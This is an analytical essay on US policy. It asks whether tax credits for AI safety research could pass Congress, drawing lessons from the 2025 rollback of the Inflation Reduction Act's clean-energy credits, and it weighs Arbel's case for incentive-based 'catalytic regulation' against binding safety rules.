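### The American credits of 2022

The United States came close to pricing carbon in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit emissions and let companies trade permits. The Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Democrats passed subsidies instead. The Inflation Reduction Act created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law*.

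Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected its tax credits to be hard to repeal, because the companies and workers who gained from them would resist. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* reports that Republican districts were due to receive 85 percent of the investment and 68 percent of the jobs. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, January 2025) identified 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal.

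Four months later the House passed, by one vote, a bill that sharply cut the credits. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* names two members who had defended the credits but voted for the bill. One was Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the 2022 law.

The final law ended the credits for clean vehicles on 30 September 2025, according to the accounting firm EY (2025). To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to begin construction before 5 July 2026 or start operating before 2028. But the Congressional Research Service's *Technology-Neutral Clean Electricity Tax Credits Under the IRA and the OBBBA* shows that other clean technologies can still earn the full credit if construction begins before 2034. The law also raised the credit for chip plants from 25 to 35 percent.

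Few people defended the credits. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, by the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd, compares counties that received clean-energy factories with similar counties that did not. The factories brought no increase in votes for Kamala Harris in 2024. Interviews near two Ford battery plants, in Michigan and Kentucky, suggest why. People welcomed the jobs but mostly credited the state government or thought the plants would have come anyway. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions were the exception.

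The opponents were also better placed to organise, because they already lived beside the plants, while many of the future workers had not yet moved to the area. In Marshall, Michigan, three challengers won local primaries by campaigning against officials who had supported the plant.

Some advocates think the credits needed more time to build support. Bergquist and Shepherd doubt this because both projects were already under way for other reasons. Rodrik argues that ideology outweighed economic interest, because many Republicans feared reprisals from Trump or sincerely opposed green policy. In *After the Green Vortex*, Nordhaus thinks the vote discredited the theory that clean-energy subsidies create their own political coalition.

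An AI safety credit would have even fewer defenders. It would benefit a handful of companies in a few cities, and most voters would live in districts with no safety research jobs. The risk of repeal also weakens the incentive. If a developer plans to spend $40 million a year for five years, a 25 percent credit would be worth $50 million if it lasted. With a 10 percent chance of repeal before each year after the first, the developer can expect only about $41 million, equivalent to a 20.5 percent credit.

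### What happened to the safety credit

Americans for Responsible Innovation had hoped that the law that cut the clean-energy credits would include a safety credit. When the group began lobbying in March 2025, Axios expected lawmakers to find incentives "more palatable" because Republicans had almost no interest in new AI rules. The law did not include the credit, and there seems to be no public account of who decided against it or whether a committee ever considered it.

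Part of the explanation may be that the companies that stood to gain from a safety credit had more valuable tax breaks to lobby for. Leddy's *Tech group lays out tax reform priorities* reports that TechNet, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked Congress that month to keep the 21 percent corporate tax rate, restore the immediate deduction for research and extend the chip credit. The software group BSA also wanted the deduction, according to its *What to Watch on Tech in Congress’ Tax Bill* (2025). On $1 billion of research, the restored deduction saves a profitable company an extra $189 million in the first year, far more than the $10 million it would get from the safety credit on a $40 million budget.

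The House version of the bill would also have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. MacKenzie, in *Reconciliation Provision Would Preempt State AI Laws*, expected this ban to run into trouble under the Senate's rule on fiscal provisions. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The reconciliation process did not produce a reward for safety either.

As of December 2026, no bill in Congress appears to include the credit. The closest tax proposals still reward employers for training staff. H.R. 6402 would instead fund grants for safe AI research, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring safe and ethical AI development through safe AI research grants*. A bipartisan Senate bill would set up prize competitions and test facilities at national laboratories, as Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports.

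The word "safety" was a political handicap for part of this period. Axios notes that the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute CAISI in 2025 to mark its shift from safety to rapid growth. Americans for Responsible Innovation called its proposal an AI *security* incentive, although security was only one of the eight areas it covered.

### The case for catalytic regulation

In April 2026, Arbel made the fullest political argument for rewards, calling the approach "catalytic regulation". It includes tax credits, purchasing preferences, honours and other incentives that encourage safety without requiring it.

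Arbel starts from the politics of the time, when Washington saw AI as a race with China and the industry had successfully presented even light rules as European-style burdens. A tax credit imposes no compliance costs on companies that don't claim it, and senators can support it without arguing for restricting an American firm. Arbel expects this advantage to grow as the race intensifies. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen make the same point about existing remedies, which they call "largely unavailable" because people think these remedies would hobble only American firms.

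Arbel also argues that rewards would improve later rules. A legislature that wanted to require safe AI today would not know exactly what to require. Subsidised research could produce better tests and practices, and courts could then treat those practices as the standard of reasonable care when someone sues a developer for negligence. Regulators could use them too.

The third argument concerns behaviour that inspectors do not see. Arbel hopes that rewards would strengthen the people inside each laboratory who already care about safety. One example is Volvo, which began fitting three-point seat belts as standard in 1959 and let competitors use the design, although American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. Another is the nuclear industry, which set up its own safety institute after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

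Neither example involves a subsidy. Volvo shows that a company can lead on safety for commercial reasons, and the law later required seat belts from manufacturers that had not followed. The nuclear industry already had a federal regulator with the power to close its plants. These cases support the idea that voluntary safety practices can come before regulation, but they are weak evidence that paying companies would produce such practices.

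Arbel says that these measures cost little and "foreclose nothing". The claim about cost is true of a medal and roughly true of a credit on today's safety budgets. But a 10 percent credit for everyone who buys certified AI could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter for one developer's customers alone.

*Radical Optionality*, another proposal for the same political conditions, would also place almost no burden on AI companies and leave the cost to taxpayers. But it would spend the money on the government's ability to act, by building strong regulatory institutions with flexible powers and good information. This is a more direct way to prepare for later rules than subsidies are.

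### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection to a credit is that it gives public money to some of the richest companies in the world. House Republicans called the clean-energy credits "Green Corporate Welfare" in a paper cited by Georgetown Law's *How the Inflation Reduction Act May Take a Similar Path*, and opponents could just as easily say the same of an AI credit. Arbel replies that the credit is meant to change what rich companies work on. That is a good answer if the credit changes their decisions, but the evidence on large firms leaves this in doubt.

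A credit also reduces revenue by an amount that Congress doesn't control. Arbel replies that legislators could increase support if AI advances quickly and reduce it if progress stalls. The 2025 proposal would have expired after ten years. An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider the credit, although it gives recipients a reason to lobby for an extension.

Lobbying could also widen the definition of safety. Narotzki reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in their draft, preferred tax measures partly because lobbyists can influence ordinary regulation, but conceded that companies might press for weaker standards and exploit loopholes in the tax code. The same imbalance that helps a subsidy pass also makes it easy to expand. In the earlier example of a broad definition, one developer gained an extra $50 million a year by counting product work as safety, and most taxpayers wouldn't notice the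 few words that allowed it. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen propose audits and signed statements, which can enforce a definition but can't stop Congress from loosening it.

The most serious political objection is that developers could cite a subsidy to argue against binding rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that a country must give up regulation to win the AI race, and argues that national security requires stronger rules. On this view, designing policy around current opposition to regulation concedes too much.

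Arbel replies that rewards and rules work together. Whether they do depends on how much pursuing one reduces the other's chance of passing. Suppose a credit has a 30 percent chance of passing and would remove 2 units of risk, while a binding standard has a 10 percent chance and would remove 10. The credit is easier to pass, but the standard has the larger expected benefit, 1 unit compared with 0.6. Campaigning for both is better than campaigning for the standard alone unless it cuts the standard's chance of passing below 4 percent.

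Nobody has measured this effect for AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the credit's main advocate, still joined many other groups in a letter of 16 September 2026 urging the Senate to include "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" in any AI law, along with compulsory independent audits. The letter says that voluntary commitments reach only as far as companies allow. But Congress never passed the credit, so developers never had the chance to cite it as a reason to oppose those standards. Arbel does not treat incentives as the only tool either. Another essay listed on AI Frontiers' *Yonathan Arbel* page supports taxation and a government right to pause AI.

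### Whether only subsidies are feasible

Arbel's description of Washington was reasonable in April 2026 but needed revision by September. Alarm grew that month after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. Senate negotiators were already discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted to let the government block some releases, with a role for the federal courts, according to Rozen (2026) in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

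Several members of both parties had binding measures of their own. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes three:

- Obernolte and Trahan's bill would make large developers publish their safety frameworks, and would override state laws on AI development for three years.
- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.
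- A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

In June, another House Republican introduced a bill to make developers report serious incidents (PYMNTS, *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents*, 2026).

None of this produced a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", and Trump called the danger a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to call for mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. Support from a leading developer weakens the argument that the industry will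 fight every rule. But Trump told foreign leaders the same month that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

Binding rules were already in force outside Congress. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law is modest, but it passed in the state where most leading American developers are based.

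Tax proposals have also moved forward, through Warner's and Wyden's plans for data centres. Neither plan pays for safety work, but by the end of 2026 each had a senator behind it, while the safety credit had none. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, which would put Wyden in line to lead the Senate Finance Committee, where tax law is written. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) says the election could also bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

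The claim that only subsidies are feasible is therefore too strong. It was a prediction about what Congress would accept, and so far Congress has passed neither a safety credit nor a binding federal safety standard. Still, a tax credit is less likely to provoke a veto than a mandate or a new tax, because it places no requirements on companies that don't claim it. This matters because Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. But someone in Congress still has to introduce the credit.
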